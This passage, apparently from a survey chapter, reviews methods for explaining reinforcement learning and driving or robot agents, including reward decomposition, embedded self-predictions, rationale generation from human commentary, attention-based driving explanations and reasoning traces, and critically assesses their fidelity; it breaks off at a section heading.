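| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 85.7% |
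| Average Q-values of the two paths | 66.7% |
| Map coloured by Q-value | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

With about 20 people in each group, only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Participants also rated the influence explanations highest on every scale except trust.

The comparison is flawed because only the influence explanations named the dangerous objects, such as "dangerous blue obstacles". Participants mostly needed to know to avoid the blue objects, and anyone who had seen the list of rewards could have told them that. A control group that received only the sentence "blue objects carry a penalty" would show whether the predictors added anything.

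### When each event will happen

Belief maps and influence predictors both combine future steps into a single number, so a low entry, like a low Q-value, may mean that an event is far off or that it is unlikely. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) instead predict the probability of an event at each future step. They learn the expected number of times it occurs within one step, within two steps and so on, then subtract each total from the next. If a taxi is expected to make 0.2 pickups within four steps and 0.7 within five, it has a 50 per cent chance of making one at the fifth step.

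They tested this on a taxi that uses fuel and fails to move one time in ten because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a pickup at about step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger at about step 18 or later. A person watching the taxi turn towards the petrol station could learn from the predictions why it turned and what it would do next.

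Ruggeri and colleagues trained these predictors after the policy was finished, which again shows that the impossibility theorem covers only recovery from values. Unlike the outsider with a model, they needed only further experience of the task. The predictors recover the policy's future behaviour, which the researchers could check against exact calculations. For drop-offs after the action the policy chose, the typical error was about 1.4 percentage points, and the largest error averaged 12 points over ten training runs. After actions the policy did not choose, the largest error averaged 44 points for drop-offs and 78 for ordinary moves. Contrastive explanations depend on predictions for these unchosen actions, so a few explanations could be badly wrong.

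*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) returns to forward simulation because it works on an existing agent without retraining, although it needs a simulator. The agent controls the water levels in four connected tanks. Language models interpret a user's question, choose a tool to answer it and describe the result. The system chose the right tool 96.7 per cent of the time, which shows that it interpreted the questions correctly but not that its descriptions of the agent were accurate.

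Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, changed the agent's network to output the reward expected at each of the next steps, plus a total for everything later. The agent adds these up to get the Q-value. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down, but these totals reveal little about why the drone chooses one route. The separate rewards show that both routes earn 4 points and that the drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

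They retrained existing Atari agents this way, and in one set of runs the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games. The explanations are true of the retrained agents, which may differ from the ones people originally wanted to understand. Unlike a belief map, which is a separate record, the expected rewards determine how the agent acts. It chooses the action with the highest total expected reward, so an error in these expectations can change what it does.

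## Building the explanation into the agent's choice

A belief map explains a Q-value, but the agent would act the same way without it. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) makes the explanation part of the decision. In its *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model, the agent predicts things about its own future that people can understand, such as whether it will land safely, and must calculate its Q-values from those predictions alone.

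### Predicting things other than reward

The predictions are general value functions, like the entries of a belief map. Somebody first chooses a list of features, F, which are numbers that the training software can record at every step. For a spacecraft, one feature might be the fuel burned in that step, and another might be 1 at the moment of a safe landing and 0 otherwise. The general value function of a feature is its average discounted total from now on:

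Q_F(s, a) = average of [ F₀ + γ·F₁ + γ²·F₂ + … ]

This is the formula for a Q-value with the feature in place of the reward, and the agent can learn it the same way. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) points out that the definition needs only a process that moves from one state to the next, without rewards or actions. The same mathematics can therefore predict how long a machine will last and which fault will make it fail.

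As with belief maps, the landing prediction is a probability only if gamma is 1. Lin and colleagues used a gamma of 0.99 for their lander, so the prediction for a landing that is certain but 100 steps away is 0.37.

### From predictions to a preference

The agent turns its predictions into a Q-value with a *combining function*, C:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The simplest C multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose a lander's weights are 10 for a safe landing, −1 for each unit of fuel and −2 for tilt, and it is choosing between actions *a* and *b*:

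| Prediction | Weight | Action *a* | Action *b* | Contribution to *a*'s lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landing | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +3 |
| Fuel burned | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Tilt | −2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Q-value | | 5 | 4.2 | +0.8 |

The lander picks *a*, and the last column shows why. Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its parts add up exactly to the difference between the two Q-values, as they do here (3 − 2 − 0.2 = 0.8).

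A sound explanation can still misdescribe the agent, because the definition of soundness accepts any weights that give the right total. A weight of +0.4 on fuel and 0 on everything else also gives 0.8, because *a* burns two more units, but it would count burning fuel as an advantage. The explanation in the table is better because it uses the lander's own weights.

An agent with dozens of features needs a shorter answer. A *minimal sufficient explanation* is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The software finds it by sorting the advantages from largest to smallest and adding them until the total exceeds the disadvantages. The disadvantages of *a* total 2.2 and its safer landing contributes 3, so the lander can answer "because a safe landing is more likely". The shortened answer doesn't mention that the choice uses two more units of fuel.

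### Splitting up the reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same arithmetic in a simpler design. The design splits the reward into named parts and learns a separate Q-value for each, and these add up to the full Q-value. This *reward decomposition* is an ESP model whose features are the parts of the reward and whose weights are all 1. Its minimal explanations also name the main disadvantages, so the lander's answer would become "because a safe landing is more likely, although it takes more fuel".

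The parts must describe what the agent will do. An earlier method, HRA, updated each part as if the agent would next take the best action for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it on a grid containing gold and treasure. Standing directly below a treasure chest, the HRA agent repeatedly drove into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate Q-values showed that each of the other moves seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold within reach, while collecting the treasure would end the episode. But the gold estimate assumed that the agent would then go to the gold, which it never did. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' influence predictors also assume the best action for their own source, so they have the same weakness when used as forecasts.

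Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the highest total. They prove that, when the values are stored in tables, each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. On the grid, the learned parts almost exactly matched the true values.

They also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. Its reward includes *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards for things like slowing down, which designers add to speed up learning. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the shaping rewards for speed and distance decided the agent's choices, and the real rewards for landing or crashing had little effect. The agent landed well, so nobody would have noticed this from its behaviour.

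The separate values also exposed a programming problem that a single Q-value would have hidden. Some HRA agents predicted large positive totals for penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights.

Saulières describes a use closer to robotics, where a robot works with a person and a chart compares two speeds for the robot on four types of reward. Ruggeri and colleagues show how to split each type of reward by time step, so an explanation can cover both the type of reward and when it will arrive.

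### Training an agent on its own predictions

Reward decomposition can only give reasons that the designer wrote into the reward. In a game where the only reward is 1 for a win, there are no parts to separate. The ESP model can use any feature, but it has to learn how the features relate to reward, which makes training circular. The predictions describe what the agent's policy will do, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, which C calculates from the predictions. If C learns to put more weight on landing, the lander flies differently and its fuel predictions become wrong. Correcting them changes the Q-values, which may change the policy again.

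Lin and colleagues use one neural network for the predictions and another for C, and keep a frozen copy of both. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, sometimes at random, and stores each move with its reward and features.
2. For a random batch of stored moves, the frozen copy picks the best action in the next state, a\*.
3. The prediction network shifts towards the features just recorded plus γ times the frozen copy's predictions for a\*.
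4. The combining network shifts towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of a\* from the frozen copy. The prediction network does not change in this step.
5. From time to time, the current networks replace the frozen copy.

The frozen copy keeps the policy fixed while the predictions adjust to it. Training the networks separately also preserves the meaning of the predictions. If errors in the Q-value could alter the prediction network, its "fuel" output might come to represent something else that happened to help predict reward.

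Lin and colleagues prove that a version with tables works. That version rounds the predictions so that each combination falls into one of a finite number of cells, and C stores a single Q-value per cell. The policy then converges to the best one, and the predictions come within any chosen margin of their true values, under these conditions:

- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink in the way that ordinary Q-learning requires.
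- It replaces the frozen copy rarely enough for learning to settle in between.
- A tiny change in the predictions does not move them into another cell.
- The features are rich enough. If two actions' updated predictions fall into the same cell, the actions must also have the same updated Q-value.

The last condition fails if fuel is the only feature, because an action that leads to a landing and one that leads to a crash may burn the same amount. C would then have to assign them the same value.

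The theorem's third condition fails when a prediction falls on a border between cells, and rounding always creates such borders. The proof also assumes a single best policy. If two routes are equally good, the agent could keep switching between them, so that its predictions never settle. It is an open question whether the result holds if the frozen copy is replaced after every step. As with belief maps, there is no guarantee for neural networks, so the evidence for the trained agents comes from experiments.

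### When the combining function is a network

When C is a neural network, the predictions have no fixed weights, because the effect of one may depend on the others. For example, a lander's speed may matter only if it is about to touch down. Lin and colleagues calculate weights using *integrated gradients*, a method others developed to score how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output.

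The method moves in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one. At points along the line (30 in their software), it measures the *gradient*, which is how fast C's output changes as each prediction changes. The average gradient is that prediction's weight:

contribution = (prediction for *a* − prediction for *b*) × average gradient along the line

Suppose C multiplies the chance of landing by a bonus that shrinks with time. Action *a* has a 0.9 chance of a bonus of 6, so its Q-value is 5.4. Action *b* has a 0.5 chance of a bonus of 10, so its Q-value is 5. The gradient for the chance is the bonus, which averages 8 along the line, and the gradient for the bonus is the chance, which averages 0.7. Action *a*'s higher chance contributes 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, and its smaller bonus contributes −4 × 0.7 = −2.8. These add up to 0.4, the difference between the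 two Q-values, so the explanation is sound.

Other sound explanations give different numbers. If the chance is changed first and then the bonus, the chance contributes +4 and the bonus −3.6. In the opposite order, the chance contributes +2.4 and the bonus −2. The straight line is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the agent's decision favors it over other paths. It also passes through combinations of predictions that no available action would produce.

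Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies to methods, such as integrated gradients, whose contributions always add up to the difference in output and which treat sums of models consistently. For models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing on questions about the model's behavior, including whether it relies on a misleading feature. They also find that running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better.

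That check requires little computation in an ESP agent, because C's only input is a short list of numbers. In the example with fixed weights, lowering *a*'s landing prediction from 0.9 to *b*'s 0.6 reduces the Q-value of *a* from 5 to 2. This is below *b*'s 4.2, so the lander would have chosen *b*. This shows that the landing prediction made the difference, however one divides up the credit.

### Performance and accuracy

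Lin and colleagues tested the model on Lunar Lander, cart-pole and Tug of War, a strategy game they built inside StarCraft 2. Each player defends one base in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Before each wave of fighting, the players buy buildings that produce three types of unit, each strong against one type and weak against another. A player wins by destroying an enemy base, and the only reward is 1 for a win. The agent may have to choose among thousands of possible purchases.

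Requiring the agents to base their decisions on readable predictions did not make them perform worse. Over ten training runs per agent, the ESP agents for Lunar Lander and cart-pole matched the final performance of ordinary deep Q-learning agents and learned about as fast. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well or better. With 17 features, such as the damage each type of unit would do to each base, the ESP agent won nearly every game against the opponent it trained with.

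One comparison agent had the same networks but no training on the features, so its 17 middle numbers had no set meaning. It never learned Tug of War. With 131 middle numbers it did learn, but more slowly than the ESP agent. The human-provided features seem to have helped the agent learn as well as making it easier to explain.

To check the predictions, Lin and colleagues simulated each agent's policy many times from a set of test states, trying every possible first action, and compared the results with the agent's predictions. The errors were small by the end of training. But the test states came from the agent's own runs, so the check provides little evidence about how accurate the predictions are in unfamiliar situations.

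### Faults that the explanations exposed

Many of the explanations made sense. In one state, the lander was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent preferred the main engine to the left one, which would have made the rotation worse. The prediction about landing safely was enough on its own to explain this preference. The agent also preferred the main engine to firing no engine, because of the main engine's effect on speed.

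In cart-pole, Lin and colleagues compared two mirror-image states. When the cart was near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the edge. When the cart was near the left edge, the agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the edge. Its explanation was that this would keep the pole upright. The agent had learned to avoid one edge but not the other, presumably because it had rarely been near the left edge in training.

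In Tug of War, an agent facing a new opponent had enough money to defend its bottom base against a large attack. It bought only one building there and lost. Its predictions showed that a larger purchase would have defended the base, but C gave more weight to the damage that the agent expected to do later in the top lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it with an attack like this.

Anyone watching could have seen that these moves were mistakes, but the explanations also show where each mistake arose. The Tug of War agent correctly predicted that the larger purchase would protect its base but weighed that prediction badly, so an engineer would start by checking how the agent weighs its predictions. In another game, an agent predicted negative numbers of surviving units, so the fault was in its predictions.

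Lin and colleagues picked all these examples and judged them by their own understanding of the tasks. They ran no user study and did not retrain the agents to confirm their diagnoses. Explaining one purchase by the agent with 131 features took eleven groups of charts, so most users would see only the minimal explanation.

### What a sound explanation leaves out

An explanation can be sound, meaning that it correctly accounts for the agent's preference, even when the agent's forecast is wrong. If the lander in the table predicts a 0.9 chance of landing safely and the real chance is 0.5, the contributions still add up to 0.8 and the explanation is still sound. Unlike an error in a P-table, a wrong forecast can also cause the agent to make a bad choice.

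C itself remains opaque, so a user can learn that landing contributed 3.2 to a decision but not why the network gave it that weight. The network may also respond to differences between predictions that are too small to mean anything to a person.

The prediction network is just as hard to interpret. If the corridor robot were built as an ESP agent, it could truthfully explain that it rolled forward because it predicted it would reach the charger, but it couldn't explain whether that prediction came from the light or the tape.

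People also have to supply the features. Lin and colleagues accept that this is controversial, but argue that useful features often exist already and that explanations without them, such as maps of important pixels, are harder to interpret. In their experiments, most features came from the simulator's variables or its reward calculation. A real robot would need sensors or human labels to record, for example, whether a cup was upright, but only during training, because afterwards the network predicts the feature from the robot's ordinary input.

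In the TalkToAgent system, Kim and colleagues give a language model the code of an agent's reward function and ask it to rewrite the function as named parts. This saves an engineer time, but the agent has already trained on the undivided reward, so it never used the parts to choose an action.

### Robots and larger models

Some recent robot learning methods already have much of what such an explanation needs, but use it for other purposes. *SLAC* (2025) trains real robots with a separate Q-value for each part of the reward, because this makes learning easier. It also computes each Q-value from only the relevant parts of the action. For example, the Q-value for driving to the right place might depend only on the movement of the robot's base, so an explanation built on it could not attribute progress in driving to the gripper.

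*VaDar* (2026) takes a weighted sum of separate Q-values for a task's subgoals, with weights that depend on which subgoals the agent has completed. Since the weights are the same for every action in a given state, the difference between two actions' total Q-values would split exactly into one contribution per subgoal, as in the lander's table.

*LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds explanatory predictions to a vision-language-action model with about 6 billion parameters. With each movement, the model outputs a progress score, the movements it predicts up to the next meaningful event (such as closing the gripper on an object) and an estimate of how unreliable its current command is. The progress score feeds the event prediction, and both can feed the network that generates movements. People again had to supply the features, since human annotators checked every event in the training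 data.

As with the ESP agents, the extra predictions did not reduce performance. In a small preliminary experiment on five simulated tasks, a model trained only to act succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time. Adding the explanatory outputs late in training raised this to 72.8 per cent, and including them from the start raised it to 79.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The model's explanations are less closely tied to its actions than an ESP agent's are. The progress score is trained on recorded attempts, including failures by other robot models, so it does not specifically predict what this model will do. The movement network also receives the camera and instruction data directly, and can produce movements from these regardless of the explanatory outputs. In an ESP agent, by contrast, the predictions are the only input to C.

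On four of the seven real-robot tasks, Lou and colleagues disconnected the event prediction from the movement network because the robot did better without it. The robot could still display the next event it predicted, but the prediction no longer influenced its movements. The connection clearly affects behaviour, since in simulation the model opened a microwave 2 per cent of the time with the connection and 62 per cent without it, and arranged coloured blocks 90 per cent of the time with it and 78 per cent without. These results compare separately trained versions, so they don't establish that a particular predicted event caused a particular movement. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that establishing this would require interventions, such as moving an object or blocking the camera's view, which they have not yet carried out.

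## Learning to explain from human commentary

An ESP agent can only give reasons built from features someone listed in advance. People explain their own actions without such a list, so some researchers trained explanation systems on what people say. One system learned from the explanations that players of the arcade game Frogger gave for their own moves. Another learned from sentences people wrote about videos of someone else driving.

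Both systems date from 2017 to 2019 and use small, single-task networks. Larger vision-language-action models have since replaced them. For example, *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains such a model to follow traffic rules, and other driving models write out their reasons before acting.

### Frogger players who think aloud

In Frogger, a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river, where it jumps between floating logs. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, asked 12 people to explain their moves aloud as they played. The players then matched their transcribed words to their moves, producing 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces suitable sentences for any position and move, and this gave them a test with known right answers.

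The software treats explanation as translation. It writes the board and the move as a string of symbols, and an *encoder-decoder network*, a design used for translating between languages, turns the string into English. The first half of the network compresses the symbols into a list of numbers, and the second half produces a sentence from those numbers, one word at a time.

A sentence counted as correct if the most similar sentence in the grammar came from the right rule. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network was correct 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always using the most common rule.

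This accuracy measures agreement with the researchers' rules, which are separate from the agent's policy. The network receives the position before the move, the move and the position after it, but no Q-values. Two agents with different policies would therefore get the same explanation for the same move. Because the network sees the position after the move, it can also give a reason that became visible only after the agent had chosen.

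*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that dropped the grammar and was trained on people's own words. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and players could correct the automatic transcript. Sixty players produced more than 2,000 explained moves.

The researchers trained two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, because a Q-learning agent could play well with that view. The "complete-view" version received the whole board. For one move to the left, the focused-view network generated the explanation that the frog could now jump onto the next log, while the complete-view network's explanation was that the logs further up looked unlikely to arrive in time.

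### How people rated the sentences

In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots fetch food across a field of boulders in a version of Frogger with new graphics. The robots made identical moves. One gave generated reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. Participants were least satisfied with the robot that displayed numbers and most satisfied with the one that gave reasons, which one participant said felt like "a friend rather than a robot".

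In 2019, 128 people rated three sentences explaining each of five moves: a generated one, the best one from a human player, and one picked at random from the players' sentences. The generated sentences scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four scales, which included confidence in the agent and understanding of its behaviour. They scored lower than the best human sentences. The comparison with random sentences is a weak test because a random sentence may not fit the move, for example by mentioning cars when the frog is on a log.

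Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network. Complete-view sentences gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while focused-view sentences did so for 15. They also preferred complete-view sentences from a robot that had made a mistake, by 46 to 17. But if the agent has only a 7-by-7 window, the complete-view version is more likely to give a false reason, because it can cite a log that the agent had no information about.

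The moves in these videos also came from human players, not a trained agent. The ratings therefore show that the network can explain people's moves in terms that other people accept, but not how well it would explain an agent's.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same three types of robot, had less favourable results. It compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI. On all five measures, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons. In the other group, only the friendliness ratings reliably favoured it over the robot that just announced its moves. The differences on the other four measures (confidence, intelligence, understandability and willingness to give the robot a second chance) could have been random.

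In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) found something similar with two simulated robots that played a board game. People rated the robot that explained its moves as more lively and human-like than the one that only announced them, but not as more competent, intelligent or likeable.

### The case for deliberate rationalization

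In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues knowingly gave up fidelity, writing that the explanations their method generated need not reflect how the agent really decided. They called the method "AI rationalization" but renamed it "rationale generation" in 2019, partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

Ehsan and colleagues start from human conversation, where people often make up plausible reasons for their own behaviour and listeners accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind. They expect listeners to accept a machine's explanations in the same way, with three practical benefits: non-experts can understand the explanations without training, human-like communication builds rapport and willingness to use the system, and the explanations arrive quickly enough for people and machines to work together in real time. If somebody needs a more accurate account, the designer can add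 another method.

The studies support the claim about ease of understanding fairly well, at least compared with raw numbers. The claim about speed is weaker. Generating a sentence is probably faster than rerunning a decision many times, as Debrief does, but displaying a Q-value takes no extra time.

The comparison with people has a more serious problem. When a person makes up a reason that sounds right, it often is right, because the listener has a similar mind and similar experience. This is much less likely with an agent that learned differently, and Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that reinforcement learning does not learn to play Frogger as people do. An explanation based on human habits is most likely to be wrong when the agent does something no person would do, which is when people most want an explanation.

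People also use these explanations for more than rapport. In the 2019 study, one participant wanted detailed reasons from a faulty robot because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". There was no such reasoning to fix, since the network had produced the explanation without any input from the policy. An engineer who trusted the explanation could spend days on the wrong fault.

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) adapts the same kind of network to a robot that picks up and places objects. Explanations that included the context of a failure helped non-experts choose the right fix, though this benefit depends on the explanation identifying the fault correctly.

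*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that building AI to make its explanations plausible raises an ethical issue. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading, and the paper treats plausibility as an aim of the person explaining.

Explanations can cause harm unintentionally. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe how their own experiment led people to misplace their trust. Their numerical robot displayed unlabeled Q-values, and people with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Some of those without a background did so because they couldn't understand the numbers. Although non-experts in the study by Cruz and colleagues rated explanations with Q-values as nearly useless, people can evidently be impressed by numbers they don't find useful.

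Deliberate rationalization seems acceptable where nobody will act on the stated reason, as with a character in a game. Elsewhere, rewording the explanation would remove much of the problem. "A player might move up here because the road is clear" is as easy to understand as "I moved up because the road was clear", but it is not a claim about the agent.

### A driving network with attention

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations that depend on the controller's internal state. They call these "introspective" and contrast them with rationalizations.

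Their controller is a neural network that takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, together with measurements such as the car's speed. It predicts an acceleration and a change of course. The network divides the picture into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes each of the 240 regions by a list of 64 numbers, x. It then gives every region an *attention weight*, written α (alpha). The weights add up to 1, and the network passes on only the weighted sum:

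y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

If a traffic light's region has a weight of 0.6 and a tree's has 0.001, the light's numbers can strongly affect the sum, while the tree's can hardly affect it. Plotting the weights over the picture shows which regions may have influenced the controller.

The controller learned by imitating recordings of human drivers. An extra penalty made it concentrate its weights on fewer regions, which made the maps easier to read but the driving predictions slightly worse. With the penalty that gave the best explanations, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. Both errors are about as large as the deceleration in everyday braking, so the network's choice often differed considerably from the human driver's.

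A second network writes the sentences. Kim and colleagues trained it after the controller, which they kept fixed. It receives information from a series of frames and the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. It then produces a description, such as "the car slows down", and a reason, such as "because the light is red". They compared three versions:

- With *strong alignment*, the text network has no weights of its own for regions of the picture. It receives the weighted sum y directly from the controller.
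- With *weak alignment*, it has its own weights, but training penalises it for differing from the controller's.
- The rationalization version has its own weights and no such penalty. It still receives the predicted acceleration and change of course.

The penalty for weak alignment uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

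difference = sum over all regions of [ controller's α × log(controller's α / text network's α) ]

With only two regions, if the controller's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the text network's are 0.5 and 0.5, the difference is about 0.37. If the weights match, it is 0.

### The BDD-X dataset

To train the text network, Kim and colleagues collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). It has 6,984 videos, each about 40 seconds long, with more than 26,000 explained actions. Paid annotators who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined they were driving instructors. For each action, they described what the driver was doing and, in a separate box, explained why. In a typical pair, the car is moving into the left lane because the school bus in front is stopping.

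BDD-X has remained in use longer than the system it was made for. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes the dataset as a benchmark for research on vision-language models that explain driving and predict actions.

Two annotators worked separately on 998 of the videos so that the quality of the data could be checked. Kim and colleagues compared the annotators' sentences using CIDEr, which measures overlap in wording and gives more credit for distinctive phrases. In 165 clips, both annotators described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored about 201 against each other. A reason copied from a different video with the same description scored 137. The annotators clearly responded to what was in each video, but somebody who knew only that the car had stopped could often guess much of the reason.

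### The scores for each version

The researchers scored the generated reasons against the annotators' sentences with CIDEr and two other measures of overlap, BLEU and METEOR. Higher is better on all three. For 250 clips, three judges also rated each description and each reason, which counted as correct if at least two judges accepted it. The table gives the results for the versions that the judges rated:

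| Version | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr | Reasons judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Both aligned versions beat the rationalization version on the automatic measures, but the judges' ratings are much less clear. Weak alignment produced acceptable reasons for 165 clips and rationalization for 160, a difference that could easily be chance. Strong alignment, which ties the text most closely to the controller, did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also gives weight to places where something important could appear, such as a stop sign, and that this may confuse the text network.

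Strong alignment may score higher on the automatic measures because the text network writes better sentences when it receives less irrelevant information, rather than because it follows the controller. Without the penalty that concentrates the controller's weights, strong alignment scored 62.2 on CIDEr, almost the same as rationalization. The larger gains appeared when the weights covered fewer regions. A version in which the text network concentrated on a few regions selected independently of the controller would have tested this explanation.

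### Whether shared attention makes an explanation introspective

Kim and colleagues define introspective explanations as those that represent causal relationships between a system's input and its behaviour. Their evidence doesn't establish that their explanations meet this definition, because the annotators explained what a human driver did. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators' sentences are observers' rationalizations, and that nobody can obtain a human account of the controller's real reasons.

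Suppose the human driver brakes for a red light, and the controller also brakes, but because of a shadow on the road. The explanation "because the light is red" would score well, and the true explanation would score badly. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-written answers to measure fidelity. Such answers reflect what people think a model should do, but an explanation has to be just as accurate when the model makes a mistake.

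Attending to a region is also different from acting on it. If the controller gives a high weight to the car in front, it may be responding to that car's brake lights, its size or its position in the lane. "Because the car in front is moving slowly" gives one possible reason, but the attention map cannot confirm it.

An attended region may have no effect on the network's predictions. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, an earlier study of steering networks, Kim and Canny (2017) grouped the attended regions into patches, then blanked out one patch at a time and measured how the predictions changed. On two sets of recordings, 62 and 58 per cent of the patches had no real effect. For example, the network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The 2018 system did not include this check, and Kim and colleagues accept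 that the regions it attends to may have no causal effect.

Research on text-processing networks raised the same doubt. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) describes a search for attention weights that differ as much as possible from a trained model's own but leave its prediction nearly unchanged. The search succeeded, so other weights could have led to the same prediction. In reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) questions what this proves, because the alternative weights do not perform as reliably as learned ones. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) treats the matter as disputed but notes that attention can still reveal when a model concentrates on the wrong part of its input.

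In driving, attention maps can help explain a network only if people can read them. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to a driving network called ChauffeurNet produced vague maps that did not make the network easier to interpret.

Alignment is defensible for two reasons. First, a region with almost no weight can contribute almost nothing to the controller's decision, so a text network that receives only the controller's weighted sum cannot base an explanation on something the controller filtered out. In one example, the controller gave weight to a vehicle ahead, and the aligned versions generated explanations that mentioned it. The rationalization version's explanation omitted the vehicle and instead described the car as turning right. Second, the controller learned by imitating people, so the usual reasons for human driving are a sensible first guess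 at the reasons for the controller's driving.

This defence shows that alignment gives the text network privileged access to the controller and rules out some false reasons, but not that the remaining reasons are true. The text network also receives the predicted acceleration, and it has learned that cars which stop are often at red lights. It could therefore write "because the light is red" from the braking alone. One could test this by painting the light green in the video and checking whether the predicted acceleration changes, and whether the sentence changes with it.

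### Asking the driver instead of an observer

Later researchers tried to improve the commentary itself. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023) used 9.5 hours of London driving in which the driver explained each action aloud. Annotators used this commentary and their own judgement to mark which road users had influenced the driver, and software turned the marks into standard sentences.

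They rebuilt the 2018 model and trained it on both datasets. The reasons it generated had a BLEU score of 41.1 on the London data but only 0.33 on BDD-X, far below the original result. They had only 70 per cent of BDD-X, which may explain part of the gap. They found no completely correct sentence in the BDD-X samples they examined. A high score is also easier to achieve on the London data, because its sentences use a vocabulary of just 34 words.

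In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor's spoken thoughts and found a regular pattern of observations, then plans, then general remarks. They generated explanations in this style with a transparent method based on decision trees. Judges found the explanations more plausible for stopping and moving off than for changing lanes.

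Live commentary replaces an observer's guess with the driver's own account, but it still describes a person rather than a network. For the same reason, *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, finds little assurance that explanations in this field are faithful. It recommends recording the vehicle software's internal processes, such as planning, and basing explanations on those records. That would help with vehicles that have a separate planning stage, but a single network that turns images directly into movements has no such stage to record.

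## Driving models that write out their reasons before acting

The text network trained on BDD-X wrote its sentence after the controller had chosen an acceleration, so the sentence could not affect the driving. Newer models first write a *reasoning trace*, text presented as the reasons for an action, and then produce the movement with the trace as one of their inputs. The stated reason can therefore be a cause of the movement, but it may not be, because the model also receives the camera images directly and may get everything it needs from them.

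### Teaching a robot to write first

The method began with robot arms, in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In the embodied version, these steps are about what a robot sees and does.

Training starts from existing recordings of robots, which contain images, instructions and movements but no reasons. Other AI models write the missing reasons as a text trace. If the instruction is to put some corn in a pot, the trace might list the plan, the current step, the direction in which the arm should move and the position of the corn in the image. The network then learns to produce the trace, followed directly by the movement, from each image and instruction.

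The people who operated the robots never gave these reasons. The same is true of the reasons used to train the driving model in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemini model wrote them after seeing the path the car would take over the next six seconds, drawn in red on the camera image, and was told to justify the driving without mentioning the path. Such text rationalizes the recorded drive, but it could still become a true explanation of the new model's driving if that model learns to act on what it writes.

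### Leaving the trace out

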